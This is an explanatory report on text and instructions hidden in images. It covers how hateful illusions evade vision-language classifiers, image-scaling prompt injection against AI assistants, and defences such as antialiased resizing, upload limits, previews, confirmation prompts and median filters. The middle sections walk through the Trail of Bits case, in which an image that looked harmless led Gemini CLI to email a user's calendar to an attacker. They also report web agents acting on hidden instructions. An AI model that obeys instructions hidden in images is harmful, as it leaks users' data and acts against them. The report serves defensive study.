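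So this encoder does represent the hidden layer, although the CLIP analysis might suggest otherwise. Its features indicate that something is there but encode the shape too weakly to identify it easily. The probes did better when they used only the patches containing the characters, which suggests that part of the problem is finding a faint signal among hundreds of irrelevant patches.

Peng and colleagues then trained the model to read such text from the full-size image alone. During training it imitated a second copy of the model, which also received a shrunken version of the image and the correct transcription. Updating only the language model barely helped, giving a score of 29.3. Updating only the encoder gave 71.1, and updating both gave 88.6. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the fix has to be made in the encoder, at least for this model. The training modestly lowered scores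 on other tasks, such as from 95.9 to 93.0 on questions about documents.

### Shrinking the image before review

If fine texture hides the message, a moderation service could shrink every image further before checking it. The SemVink experiments described earlier made this look like a near-complete solution, because shrinking raised VLMs' accuracy from almost zero to at least 91% on the 112 images in the study's test set, HC-Bench. Li and colleagues found that, at full size, instructions to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't work, nor did worked examples, and no model exceeded 10.7% even when a follow-up question named the hidden content.

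*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, with 300 images that each contain two English texts in the same place, one drawn in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512×512 pixels, ten people read 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones exactly right. Six recent models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families read most of the outlined texts but no more than 1% of the shaded ones, even when the prompt explained that two texts were present.

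At 64×64 pixels the results reversed. The models read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded texts and none of the outlined ones, and people did the same. A moderation service therefore needs to check both the full-size image and a tiny copy, because checking only the tiny copy would catch a shaded slur but miss an outlined one.

The models' mistakes could also mislead a moderator. When the prompt asked for a second text, some models supplied one unrelated to the shading. A moderation system would then record a plausible, harmless transcription, with no sign that the model had failed to read the text in the shading.

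Shrinking was much less reliable on the images from the moderation pipeline. When Peng and colleagues replaced each picture with a 40×40 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 18.2 to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's from 8.3 to 6.3. Reducing each side to an eighth instead helped Gemini less and left the other two almost unchanged.

The same team also retested the hidden-text half of HC-Bench, and no off-the-shelf model exceeded 33.9% after shrinking. Two people who were allowed to squint could read only 35.7% of those images on average. These results are far below the SemVink figures, perhaps partly because the procedures differed. The two tests shrank the images to different sizes, and SemVink's protocol allowed a follow-up question naming the answer whenever a direct question failed. Together, the results suggest that shrinking often exposes hidden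 content, but how much it helps varies greatly with the model, the image and how the question is asked.

Shrinking images may not help small models at all. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) applied the SemVink procedure to Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The model recognised 17.0% of HC-Bench at full size and 2.7% after shrinking. Safety classifiers are often small because they have to check every image, so a method that works for large VLMs may not work for them.

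Resizing an image to a classifier's 224-pixel input probably doesn't give the benefit of shrinking because it leaves too much texture. When SemVink tested a single image at different sizes, all five models failed between 128 and 512 pixels. The amount of detail left in the final input seems to matter more than the number of pixels. Qwen3.5-9B's preprocessor enlarged the 40×40 images to roughly 256×256 before encoding them, yet the model scored 68.6, compared with 26.5 on the originals.

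Filtering also helped without any shrinking. A blur that left the number of image vectors unchanged raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.4 to 39.3, whereas increasing contrast alone gave no gain. Qu and colleagues combined the two steps, blurring images and then spreading out their brightness values, which raised Q16's detection of hateful illusions from 21% to 82% and GPT-4o's from 3% to 70%. These figures cover only hateful images, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the same treatment would cause a classifier to flag.

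### Comparing several views with known symbols

Chen and Soydaner address false alarms with Adaptive View Retrieval, a method that produces seven views of each image instead of choosing one filter for all images. The views are the original, a version with stronger contrast, a version that emphasises closed outlines, three that separate foreground from background in different ways, and one with fine detail blurred away.

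The method also needs a library of templates, which are plain pictures of known slurs, symbols and harmless digits. It applies the same seven treatments to each template. A frozen CLIP encoder turns every view into a vector, and small trained networks adjust these vectors for comparison. Another trained component, the gate, decides how much weight each view should get for the image in question. Up to a scaling constant, the score for template j is

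Sⱼ = α₁c₁ⱼ + α₂c₂ⱼ + … + α₇c₇ⱼ,

where cₖⱼ is the similarity between view k of the image and view k of the template, and the weights α add up to 1. The template with the highest score is the method's best guess at the hidden message. A separate component uses the weighted views to decide whether the image is hateful.

The test mixed hateful illusions with harmless ones containing digits. Chen and Soydaner report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful images flagged and the share of harmless images passed. A classifier that passes or flags everything scores 50%. Adaptive View Retrieval flagged 95.9% of the hateful images and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. A model trained the same way on the original view alone reached 79.5%. Untrained fixed filters reached about 60% at best. Some exposed more of the hidden messages but also produced false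 alarms.

Training on the frozen encoder's output recovered a good deal (79.5%), even though the encoder received only the ordinary picture. CLIP's vectors must therefore contain some information about the hidden layer, much as with the probes of Qwen3.5-9B.

Most of the improvement over that model seems to come from having several views, and less from choosing among them. When the researchers gave all seven views equal weight, balanced accuracy was still 89.1%. The gate added about 4 points, but the full method's results varied by about 3 points between training runs. A service could skip the gate and keep most of the improvement, although every image would still need seven passes through the encoder.

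The method works best when the message is already in the library. Chen and Soydaner say it suits moderation teams that keep lists of known slurs and symbols but cannot discover unfamiliar hate phrases. Its performance dropped when they withheld whole families of symbols from training. The main test was less strict because it withheld only particular messages, and the dataset has several pictures of most symbols, so a variant of a test symbol could appear in training.

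Adding a new template is easy and requires no retraining, which helps when extremist groups adopt new symbols. But the method uses the template only to identify the message. The component that decides whether an image is hateful doesn't receive the matched template, so adding one may not change the decision. An operator could flag any image that closely matches a forbidden template, but that rule would have to be tested separately for false alarms.

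Of 1,170 test images, the method missed 41 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones. Most of the misses involved symbols, especially faint ones. In one miss, the method gave the blurred view the most weight, matched the symbol to a digit and passed the image. The test didn't measure how often the method would flag ordinary photos, or harmless illusions that hide a company logo or a couple's names, because every harmless image in it was a digit illusion. Nearly all uploads to a large platform are ordinary photos, so the rate of false flags on them would largely determine whether the method is usable there.

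The same seven views raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score on HC-Bench to 98.2%, but the test was lenient. An image counted as solved if any view led to an acceptable answer, and every image contained something hidden, so false alarms were impossible.

### Giving both models the same processed image

A more direct way to fix a mismatch between the classifier and the main model is to process the image once and give both models the result. Meta similarly recommends that developers submit images to Llama Guard 4 at the same resolution and aspect ratio as the images they send to Llama 4. The two models use the same vision encoder.

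There is a strong security argument for giving the classifier and the main model the same resized copy. An attacker can no longer make an image that resizes to one picture for the classifier and another for the main model, as the sloth photo with a hidden shark and boat did for two object classifiers. If a vulnerable resize reveals a violent picture to the main model, the classifier receives that picture too and has a chance to block it. Any small print that survives the resize also reaches both models. The operator can also store the shared copy, so anyone investigating a failure can see exactly what both models received.

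Both models have to receive the same final pixels, at the same size and with the same division into tiles. Sending them the same file doesn't ensure this, because two programs can resize it with different kernels, and a classifier with a smaller input will shrink it again. Suppose a service prepares the phone photo at 2212×1659 for Claude and passes that copy to a 224×224 classifier. The second resize has a β of 9.9 across and 7.4 down. With a fixed bilinear kernel, at most 5.5% of the shared copy's pixels would affect the classifier's input, so that input could differ greatly from the image Claude receives. Matching Claude's input would make the classifier more expensive to run, and services often put a small classifier in front of a large model to save money.

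Giving the classifier the same input as the main model does not help it recognize what the image contains. If the two also share an encoder, they will tend to miss the same hidden slur. This may be tolerable when only the main model will process the image, since a model that cannot read a message is unlikely to act on it. It is more dangerous when people will also see the image. Two different encoders might each catch some of what the other misses, so there is a trade-off between matching the models closely and having an independent check.

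Llama Guard 4 shows that a matching input guarantees little. Meta did not design it to classify images without accompanying text, and says it does not support AI-generated images. A hateful illusion made with generative AI and posted without text is therefore outside its intended use at any resolution.

A shared copy also doesn't restore detail that the resize erased. A person who zooms in on the original can find a mark that neither model received, and both models will treat the image as harmless. To catch the mark, the classifier would need a more detailed copy than the main model gets, so the two would no longer share the same input.

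On a social network, a classifier may have no main model to match. The audience is people, who see the same upload as a thumbnail, at the width of a phone screen and zoomed in. In 540 of the hateful illusions, the annotators found the message only after blurring or zooming out, so a user who opens such a picture at full size may miss a slur that another user reads in the thumbnail.

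## Hidden instructions in images sent to AI assistants

A safety classifier only labels an image, but an AI assistant may act on what it reads there. Many assistants can use a person's email, calendar and files, so an instruction hidden in an image could cause an assistant to take actions with them.

### A demonstration on working products

The best-known test on commercial assistants is *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security firm Trail of Bits released in August 2025. The firm's researchers prepared images that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions once a product had shrunk them. The attack worked on Gemini's web interface, command-line program (Gemini CLI) and API. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio (Google Cloud's site for trying out models), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

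The firm describes an actual data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI, which runs in a terminal. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI models access to outside tools. When a user supplied an innocent-looking image, the hidden instruction led Gemini to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker.

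Gemini CLI showed no preview, so users couldn't see the shrunken copy, a point that SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* also stresses. A preview doesn't necessarily help, however. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the small one, which could give users false confidence.

The misreading led to data loss because Gemini CLI approved the tool calls automatically. A tool call is a model's request for an outside program to do something, such as send an email. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which marked the Zapier connection as trusted. According to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, that setting skips all confirmations for the connection's tools and is off by default. Zapier's configuration overrode that cautious default, and a user who accepted the configuration may not have realised that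 it let tools run without their approval.

The demonstration is strong evidence that such attacks could get through the preprocessing used in commercial products. Trail of Bits reports no success rates, so the demonstration does not show how often they succeed. The firm expects the risk to be greater on phones and other small devices, where fixed input sizes are more common.

### Google's defences and later changes

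Two months before the demonstration, Google described its general approach to prompt injection in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, its office software. The layers include models that filter malicious instructions out of emails and files, and a confirmation step for risky actions such as deleting a calendar event. Gemini CLI has its own confirmation settings, so these protections didn't necessarily apply to it.

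Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google reproduces publicly disclosed attacks, catalogues them, and generates variants to train and test its defences. Neither post mentions image scaling, so they are evidence of a process that could catch such attacks, not of a specific fix.

Gemini CLI also limits tools in folders that the user hasn't marked as trusted. It always asks before running a tool there, even if the user has switched on automatic approval, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. It doesn't connect to MCP servers there either, so the calendar theft couldn't have happened through Zapier in such a folder. Google has also replaced older confirmation settings with a "Policy Engine", according to its *Gemini CLI changelog*. These controls restrict what an injected instruction can do, but they don't show the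 user the resized image.

Google has also described sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, as the centre of Gemini CLI's security model, although the statement quoted by SC Media was a response to a different flaw. A sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped the calendar theft, because Zapier works on the user's online accounts from outside the computer. An April 2026 fix for a Gemini CLI flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 was also unrelated. That flaw let outsiders load their own configuration into the program, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

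Google announced in May 2026 that it was folding Gemini CLI, the tested program, into Antigravity CLI, part of its platform for coding agents, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). In *Will there no longer be a Gemini/Antigravity extension available as an extension*, a user of Google's developer forum quoted a notice that Gemini CLI would stop serving free, Pro and Ultra users on June 18. Google still released a new version in August, according to its *Gemini CLI release notes*. The 2025 results therefore show how these products behaved then, and someone would have to repeat the tests to learn whether the current ones are vulnerable.

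### Measured success rates

The 84.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned earlier, comes from a December 2025 study by Zeeshan and Satti. Their attack, Chameleon, adjusts an image in response to the model's answers. The abstract gives an average success rate of 32.1% for static attacks, which don't adapt. The results section gives different figures for Chameleon, 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two versions, and doesn't describe the static baseline, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from adapting.

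Zeeshan and Satti counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected prompt or the attacker achieved some other goal. They report the same percentages for attack success and for how often the model gave "unintended classifications or responses". One of their five test prompts asked the model whether to approve or reject something based on the image, so a wrong "approve" could count as a success even if the model had read no hidden words.

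Some of these successes may therefore be ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit the network rather than the resizing. The study does not report testing the same altered images without shrinking them, which would help check this. Success rates were similar across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, ranging from 86% to 92%. This is surprising for an attack based on aliasing, which normally depends on how exactly the image is resized, unless the researchers prepared separate images for each method.

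The Chameleon study used 20 images and one model. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but they relied on a numerical measure and did not test human viewers. The average error works out to about 22 brightness levels per pixel for one version of the attack and 18 for the other, and the largest was 56. In the experiments described earlier, Quiring and colleagues treated an error below about 14 levels as a close match and one above about 45 as a failed attack. By that standard, the typical Chameleon image was not a close match, and the worst would count as a failed attack.

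Zhao and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test. They used 300 images of 512×512 pixels and four commercial VLMs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers shrank the images themselves, then asked each model to describe what it saw, including any text. Gemini 3 Pro acted as the judge, comparing each answer with the hidden instruction without receiving the image. An attack succeeded only if the model missed the instruction at 512×512 and recovered it from the smaller copy:

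| Size of the smaller copy | β | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224×224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The four models ranged from 54.3% to 62.7% at 64×64, and from 7.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 128×128. No model exceeded 10.7% at either of the two larger sizes.

Part of this decline follows from the definition of success, which requires the model to miss the instruction in the original image. As the copy approaches 512 pixels, it becomes more like the original, and at 512 only random variation between answers could produce a success. This effect can't explain much of the steep drop between 64 and 128 pixels, since both copies are far smaller than the original.

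The 64×64 result is the least relevant to real products. None of the models or classifiers compared in the first section receives images that small, and Zhao and colleagues describe the setting as a stress test. The larger sizes are more realistic, since LLaVA-1.5 uses 336×336 images and Llama Guard 4 uses tiles of the same size.

Zhao and colleagues checked only that the models missed the words at full size. They make no claim about human viewers, so a person might still notice the words in a successful attack. In two of the studies of similar images described earlier, people read at least 96% of the hidden text at full size.

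### Aliasing or coarse-scale content

Zhao and colleagues shrank their images with a Lanczos kernel, which some libraries widen as β grows and others keep 8 pixels wide. The choice of kernel alone therefore doesn't establish which effect was at work. At β = 8, even the 8-pixel kernel covers every source pixel, so an attacker would have no ignored pixels to use, but some fine detail could still alias.

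Their defence tests provide better evidence. On a separate set of 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with area averaging. If the hidden words had come from aliasing, switching to area averaging should have spoiled many of them, because an aliased picture depends on the exact weights that the resize gives to each pixel. At β = 8, for example, area averaging completely removes a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, which would otherwise fold into solid areas.

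A mild blur also left the rate at 67%, but this is weaker evidence because the blur lowers the contrast of an 8-pixel pattern by only about a quarter.

The effect almost certainly comes from coarse-scale content, which better antialiasing doesn't remove. The results at different sizes also support this, because some of the images still worked at 128×128, whereas the hidden shark in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* broke up when the output size changed by a single pixel.

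Trail of Bits attributes its own results to aliasing, and its images depended on how each product resized them. The firm still advises against choosing the least vulnerable resizing method as the main defence. The area-averaging result supports that advice for coarse-scale content, where changing the method made almost no difference.

### From reading to acting

A model can read an instruction without obeying it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether two web agents, models that operate a browser by clicking and typing, would obey. Each test page contained one of the altered images, some ordinary controls, and ten controls representing things an attacker might want the agent to use.

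Gemini 3 Flash stated the hidden instruction in 67.7% of runs, compared with 37.3% for baseline images. GPT-4o stated it in 30.3% of runs, compared with 12.7% for baseline images. The agents rarely took an action that served the attacker. Gemini did so in 12 of 300 runs (4.0%), compared with 7 (2.3%) for baseline images, and GPT-4o in 11 (3.7%), compared with 5 (1.7%). With counts this small, either difference could be due to chance.

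The task wording favoured the attack because it told the agents to identify hidden text in the image and then use the controls on the page. The page also displayed each image at its full 512×512 size. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about the gap between reading an instruction and acting on it, but it hardly tests whether downscaling reveals one.

The chance that a hidden instruction does harm through a tool can be written as a product:

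P(harm) = P(read) × P(act, given read) × P(not stopped, given act)

In the web-agent test, nothing stopped the actions, so the last factor was 1. For Gemini 3 Flash, P(read) was 0.677 and P(act, given read) was about 0.06, which gives 0.04. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.303 and about 0.12, which gives nearly the same result. GPT-4o reported the instruction less often but was twice as likely to act when it did. (The product leaves out cases in which an agent acts on words it never reports, but Gemini had none and GPT-4o had few or none.)

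Here is how the measurements differ:

| Measurement | Images | What counted as success | How the researchers decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Large, for example 4368×4368 | An injected prompt, unintended answer or other attacker goal | Signals taken from the model's answer | 84.5% |
| Scale-shift study, reading | 512×512, shrunk to 64×64 | Instruction missed at full size and recovered from the small copy | Judgement by Gemini 3 Pro | 58.75% |
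| Web agents, reading | 512×512, on a web page | Agent stated the instruction | Record of the run | 67.7% and 30.3% |
| Web agents, acting | 512×512, on a web page | Agent took an action that served the attacker | Record of the run | 4.0% and 3.7% |

The ratio of 84.5 to 58.75 therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. Only the last row measures harmful actions. Even a 4% rate could matter for an image on a popular page, because a thousand visits by similar agents would produce about 40 harmful actions if nothing stopped them.

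### Limiting upload size

Trail of Bits recommends that services reject images above a set size instead of downscaling them. If the pixels reach the model unchanged, the user and the model start from the same picture, and no resize can create a false pattern, reveal coarse content or erase detail.

Limiting the size of uploaded images works only if the limit is in pixels and matches the model's input size. A limit in megabytes, such as Anthropic's 10 MB, isn't enough, because a simple picture can have very large dimensions and still compress to a small file. A high pixel limit doesn't help much either. Microsoft's moderation service accepts images up to 7200×7200, which would still allow a scaling ratio (β) of 32 if the model behind it took 224×224 images.

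A strict limit is inconvenient because a service that refused to resize images would, under Claude's current limits, reject the 12-megapixel phone photo from the first section. The user would have to shrink it with another program, or an app would shrink it automatically, perhaps with a worse kernel. Shrinking the photo first is safer only if somebody looks at the smaller copy before sending it. OpenAI's default for GPT-6 Astra is a more practical version of a strict limit because it is high enough for the phone photo.

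Resizing is harder to avoid with some models. Gemma 3 takes only 896×896 images, so a service would have to pad smaller images and reject larger ones. A model that splits images into tiles may also shrink an accepted image to make an overview thumbnail, which reintroduces a large downscaling ratio β after the upload check.

An upload limit doesn't stop instructions that are legible at full size. A user can still send the model a screenshot without reading a line of small print at its edge.

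### Previewing the model's input

A preview lets the user see the copy that the model will receive. Trail of Bits recommends one whenever a product transforms an image, including in command-line tools and APIs. In the calendar attack, the shrunken copy had to contain words that Gemini could read, so a user who looked at it would probably have noticed them. Words hidden at a coarse scale should also be easier to notice in a small preview than in the textured original.

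The preview has to show the exact pixels the model receives. If a browser shrinks or smooths the preview to fit a window, the user sees a different image. For a tiled model, an accurate preview includes every tile and the thumbnail. An API has no user interface, so it can only return the processed image for developers to display.

An accurate preview helps only if someone examines it. A person who uploads thirty holiday photos is unlikely to check each one for unexpected text, and when an assistant fetches an image from a web page or an email, the user may have no chance to look. Neither Trail of Bits nor the two studies that measured success rates tested previews on users, so it is unknown how much previews help in practice. A service could instead have software compare the image at several sizes, as Zhao and colleagues do with a detector called ScaleGuard.

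Previews also don't reveal ordinary adversarial examples, which look normal even in the exact pixels the model receives. If some of Chameleon's successful attacks were of that kind, a preview wouldn't have stopped them.

### Confirming sensitive actions

Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, in particular a rule that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. The rule applies equally to aliased words, coarse-scale words and instructions in plain view, and the same check can cover instructions in emails and documents. In the calendar case, Gemini CLI would have had to ask the user before sending the data.

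A confirmation prompt has to cover the right action and give enough detail. Reading a calendar and sending an email are both ordinary requests, and the damage comes from combining them. Users have a real chance to object if the prompt shows the email's recipient and message, but they may mistake the action for part of the task if it shows only the tool's name.

Users can also turn off confirmation requests in advance. According to Google, Gemini CLI lets them approve a tool call once, always allow that tool, or always allow every tool from the same server. Someone who chooses the last option to avoid repeated requests has about as little protection as a user with Zapier's default configuration.

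A hidden instruction can cause harm even if the assistant doesn't use a tool. It might make the assistant misreport the terms of a contract or recommend the wrong product, and the user could act on that answer even though no confirmation step was skipped. Upload limits and previews are more useful here than confirmation steps because they can stop the instruction from reaching the model unseen.

Asking a user to confirm sensitive actions works only if someone is there to respond. Google documents a "headless" mode that lets scripts run Gemini CLI automatically, and a company might use a similar assistant to process thousands of attachments overnight. Such a system must either refuse sensitive actions, which may defeat the purpose of automation, or approve them all in advance, which recreates the condition that made the calendar theft possible.

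Fixed restrictions on tools can replace some of the missing supervision. Gemini CLI lets an operator list which tools from a server the model may use, and Gavish lists rules on chaining tools together among Google's defences. An unattended assistant that reads invoices, for example, may need to write to a payments spreadsheet but not to open a calendar or send email. If it has access only to the spreadsheet, a hidden instruction could still make it record the wrong amount, but couldn't make it email someone's calendar to a stranger.

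## Resizing methods that resist manipulation

Restrictions on tools limit what a hidden instruction can do after a model has read it. A better resizing method keeps some kinds of hidden content out of the model's copy of the image, and many programs can switch to one by changing a setting. Good methods make it very hard to swap one picture for another unnoticed, but they don't block coarse-scale content and can't keep every detail.

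### What a robust resize has to do

Quiring and colleagues set out two requirements. First, every source pixel should contribute to the result, so the kernel must be at least as wide as the scaling ratio (σ ≥ β). A narrower kernel leaves gaps between its positions, and the pixels in those gaps can have any value without affecting the result. Second, the weights should be as even as possible, because a pixel with almost no weight is nearly as useful to an attacker as one in a gap.

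Area scaling, which replaces each block of source pixels with its unweighted average, meets both requirements. The kernels that Pillow widens in proportion to β meet the first. Their weights taper towards the edges, but neighbouring kernels overlap, so a pixel at the edge of one lies near the centre of another.

A short calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose β is a whole number and an attacker changes the N = β² pixels of one block by δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_N. The output pixel changes by their average, d. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

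d² ≤ (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²) / N.

Adding this up over all the blocks limits how well a picture can be hidden. The root-mean-square difference between the altered file and the original photo must be at least as large as the difference between the hidden picture and a normal downscaled copy of that photo. Nearest neighbour at β = 10 has no such limit. Darkening one pixel in a hundred by 150 levels can change the output pixel by the full 150, while the root-mean-square change in the block is only 15.

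The same limit applies to Pillow's widened bilinear kernel at whole-number ratios, away from the image's borders, because its weights are all positive and each source pixel receives the same total weight.

### Costs in time and sharpness

Resizing methods that use every pixel are slower. At β = 10, area scaling reads 100 times as many pixels as nearest neighbour. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* reports that antialiasing can be "orders of magnitude slower" on large images. The delay hardly matters when the image then goes to a large network, which takes much longer than the resize, but Quiring and colleagues warn that the method could be too slow for real-time systems.

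Antialiasing also makes models slightly less accurate on unaltered images. In Lohn's test of 1,000 photos, switching it on in TensorFlow lowered Inception's accuracy from 86.9% to 85.0% and VGG16's from 71.3% to 69.0%. Lohn thinks blur is the likely cause. The gain on altered images was much larger, with Inception identifying the visible photo 82.1% of the time with antialiasing and 0.2% without it.

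The small remaining gap, 82.1% against 85.0%, probably comes from faint traces of the hidden picture that the averaging blends into the result. Quiring and colleagues saw similar traces after area scaling and Pillow's methods. The traces were too weak to make the network classify the image as the hidden subject, but they sometimes stopped it from recognising the original subject.

Pillow's developers rate their methods by speed and by how good a reduced image looks. Here are the star ratings on the Pillow's *Concepts* page, where "box" gives every pixel in a block the same weight and "Hamming" is a sharper alternative to bilinear:

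| Pillow method | Downscaling quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | no stars | 5 stars |
| Box | 1 star | 4 stars |
| Bilinear | 1 star | 3 stars |
| Hamming | 2 stars | 3 stars |
| Bicubic | 3 stars | 2 stars |
| Lanczos | 4 stars | 1 star |

Of the methods that use every pixel, box has the most even weights and is the fastest. A service that already runs bicubic could save time by switching to box, but the pictures would look rougher.

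Changing the resizing method in a finished product can be harder than the ratings suggest. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) points out that it may mean replacing a library, accepting lower accuracy or retraining the model.

### Defaults in current software

Developers often keep whatever their library does by default. Some of those defaults have improved since the 2020 comparison of libraries. The current entries below draw on Pillow's page, on PyTorch's *Resize* and on OpenCvSharp's *Enum InterpolationFlags*, which documents a version of OpenCV for Microsoft's .NET platform:

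| Software | Behaviour when shrinking | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow | Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos use every contributing pixel; nearest neighbour uses one | Documentation, December 2026 |
| PyTorch's Resize | Bilinear by default, with antialiasing | Documentation, December 2026 |
| PyTorch's interpolate | Antialiasing off by default | Version 2.12, 2026 |
| OpenCV | Bilinear by default | Documentation, December 2026 |
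| OpenCV | Bilinear kernel fixed at 2 pixels | Version 4.1, examined in 2020 |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear by default, antialiasing off | October 2020 |
| scikit-image | Antialiasing on by default | October 2020 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 | Bicubic, run by Pillow or PyTorch's image tools | September 2026 |

PyTorch's Resize always antialiased Pillow images in its bilinear and bicubic modes, but it originally did not antialias tensors (PyTorch's numeric arrays) by default. The same line of code could therefore be safe or vulnerable, depending on whether it received a Pillow image or a tensor. Version 0.17 turned on antialiasing by default for tensors too.

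PyTorch's lower-level interpolate function has antialiasing off by default. A developer who moves resizing from a separate preparation step into the model's code could therefore lose antialiasing without any error message. With antialiasing on and the corner-alignment setting off, the function's downscaling matches Pillow's.

OpenCvSharp's documentation recommends the area method for shrinking images because it avoids moiré, but lists bilinear as the default. Anyone who calls OpenCV's resize without choosing a method therefore gets bilinear.

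The findings on open VLMs are fairly reassuring. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that the image processors they audited offered only Pillow and PyTorch's image tools, not OpenCV or TensorFlow. With the defaults above, a bicubic resize in either tool widens its kernel as β grows, which leaves little for the original image-scaling attack to exploit. The audit doesn't cover closed models, or small classifiers that a company may have built with OpenCV years ago and still runs in front of a newer model.

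### Attacks designed for robust kernels

The original attack doesn't work on area scaling, but this proves little, since nobody had designed it for that method. Quiring and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. They again compared the altered file with the original photo by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which has this formula:

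PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between the two images' pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving the typical error adds about 6 decibels (dB).

They tried two strategies. One spread small changes over all the pixels of each block, and the other changed as few pixels as possible. They first used random pairs of photos. They then gave the attacker an advantage by choosing, for each hidden picture, the original photo that most resembled it when shrunk, and reported the 100 best new pairs:

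| Pairs of photos | Strategy | Average PSNR | Equivalent error per pixel (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Changes spread over each block | 8.6 dB | 95 |
| Random | Fewest pixels changed | 6.7 dB | 118 |
| Best matched | Changes spread over each block | 16 dB | 40 |
| Best matched | Fewest pixels changed | 12 dB | 64 |

In every test, the attacker got the network to classify the downscaled copy as the hidden subject. But the hidden subject was also visible in every full-size file, where the changes had largely overwritten the original photo. Even the strategy that changed the fewest pixels had to alter about half of them in most images, and 28% in the cases most favourable to the attacker.

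The study counts an attack as failed below 15 dB, and the best-matched pairs reach 16 dB. Quiring and colleagues still judged these attacks failures after looking at the images, but they didn't show the images to the 36 viewers who had assessed other methods. Their judgement is plausible, since the inequality above rules out good concealment unless the two pictures are already alike. The decibel figure alone couldn't settle the question because it averages over the whole image. If an attacker changed one digit on a price tag, the figure would stay high, although anyone who looked at the tag would notice.

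To test Pillow's widened kernels, the researchers limited how much the full-size image could change and checked whether the attack could still produce the hidden picture. At β between 4 and 5, it never succeeded against bilinear resizing and succeeded once in 120 attempts against bicubic, leaving obvious traces in that image. Against area scaling, by contrast, the attack had produced the intended output but visibly altered the full-size image.

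### Rebuilding the pixels that a resize uses

A developer who can't change the kernel can clean the image before the existing resize runs. Quiring and colleagues proposed a selective median filter for this purpose, which works in five steps:

1. Work out from the resizing method and the output size which source pixels the resize will use.
2. Take a window around each of these pixels, 2β pixels wide and 2β high.
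3. Ignore the pixel itself and any others in the window that the resize will use, since an attacker may have altered them.
4. Replace the pixel with the median of those that remain, which is the middle value when they are sorted by brightness.
5. Run the resize as usual.

With nearest neighbour at β = 10, the window contains 400 pixels. The resize uses four of them, and the filter takes the median of the other 396. If those show sky with a brightness of about 200 and an attacker has set the central pixel to 50, the median is still about 200, so the filter returns the pixel to roughly the brightness of the sky. To keep it at 50, the attacker would have to make about half of the surrounding pixels at least that dark, and the patch would no longer look like sky. A minority of extreme values barely changes a median, whereas an average would shift a little with each altered pixel.

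The filter rebuilds the image from pixels that the resize ignores, so it cannot work if the kernel covers every pixel. The attacker then has no ignored pixels to exploit either.

A second version, the selective random filter, replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour from the same window instead of the median. It is faster at large ratios because finding a median requires examining the whole window, which grows with β². However, it adds noise, and the same upload can give slightly different results each time, which makes moderation decisions harder to reproduce.

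Both filters stopped every altered image in the first round of tests, which used attacks that made no allowance for them. The more demanding question was whether the network would recognise the original photo again. Here is how often it did so for OpenCV's methods, together with the effect on unaltered images:

| Filter and images | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter, altered images | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
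| Median filter, unaltered images | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random filter, altered images | 89.3% | 97.7% | 91.4% |
| Random filter, unaltered images | 89.1% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Results for TensorFlow's methods and Pillow's nearest neighbour were similar. The median filter never fell below 98.9% and the random filter never below 88.1%. With nearest neighbour, the random filter did about equally badly on altered and unaltered images, so most of its errors there must come from the random choice of pixels, not from leftovers of the attack. The median filter also improved on area scaling by removing the altered pixels instead of blending them in.

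Across 2,000 images, the two filters and area scaling took noticeably longer than nearest-neighbour scaling. The filters were still almost ten times faster than a single pass through VGG19, so they would add little to the processing time of a service that runs a large model.

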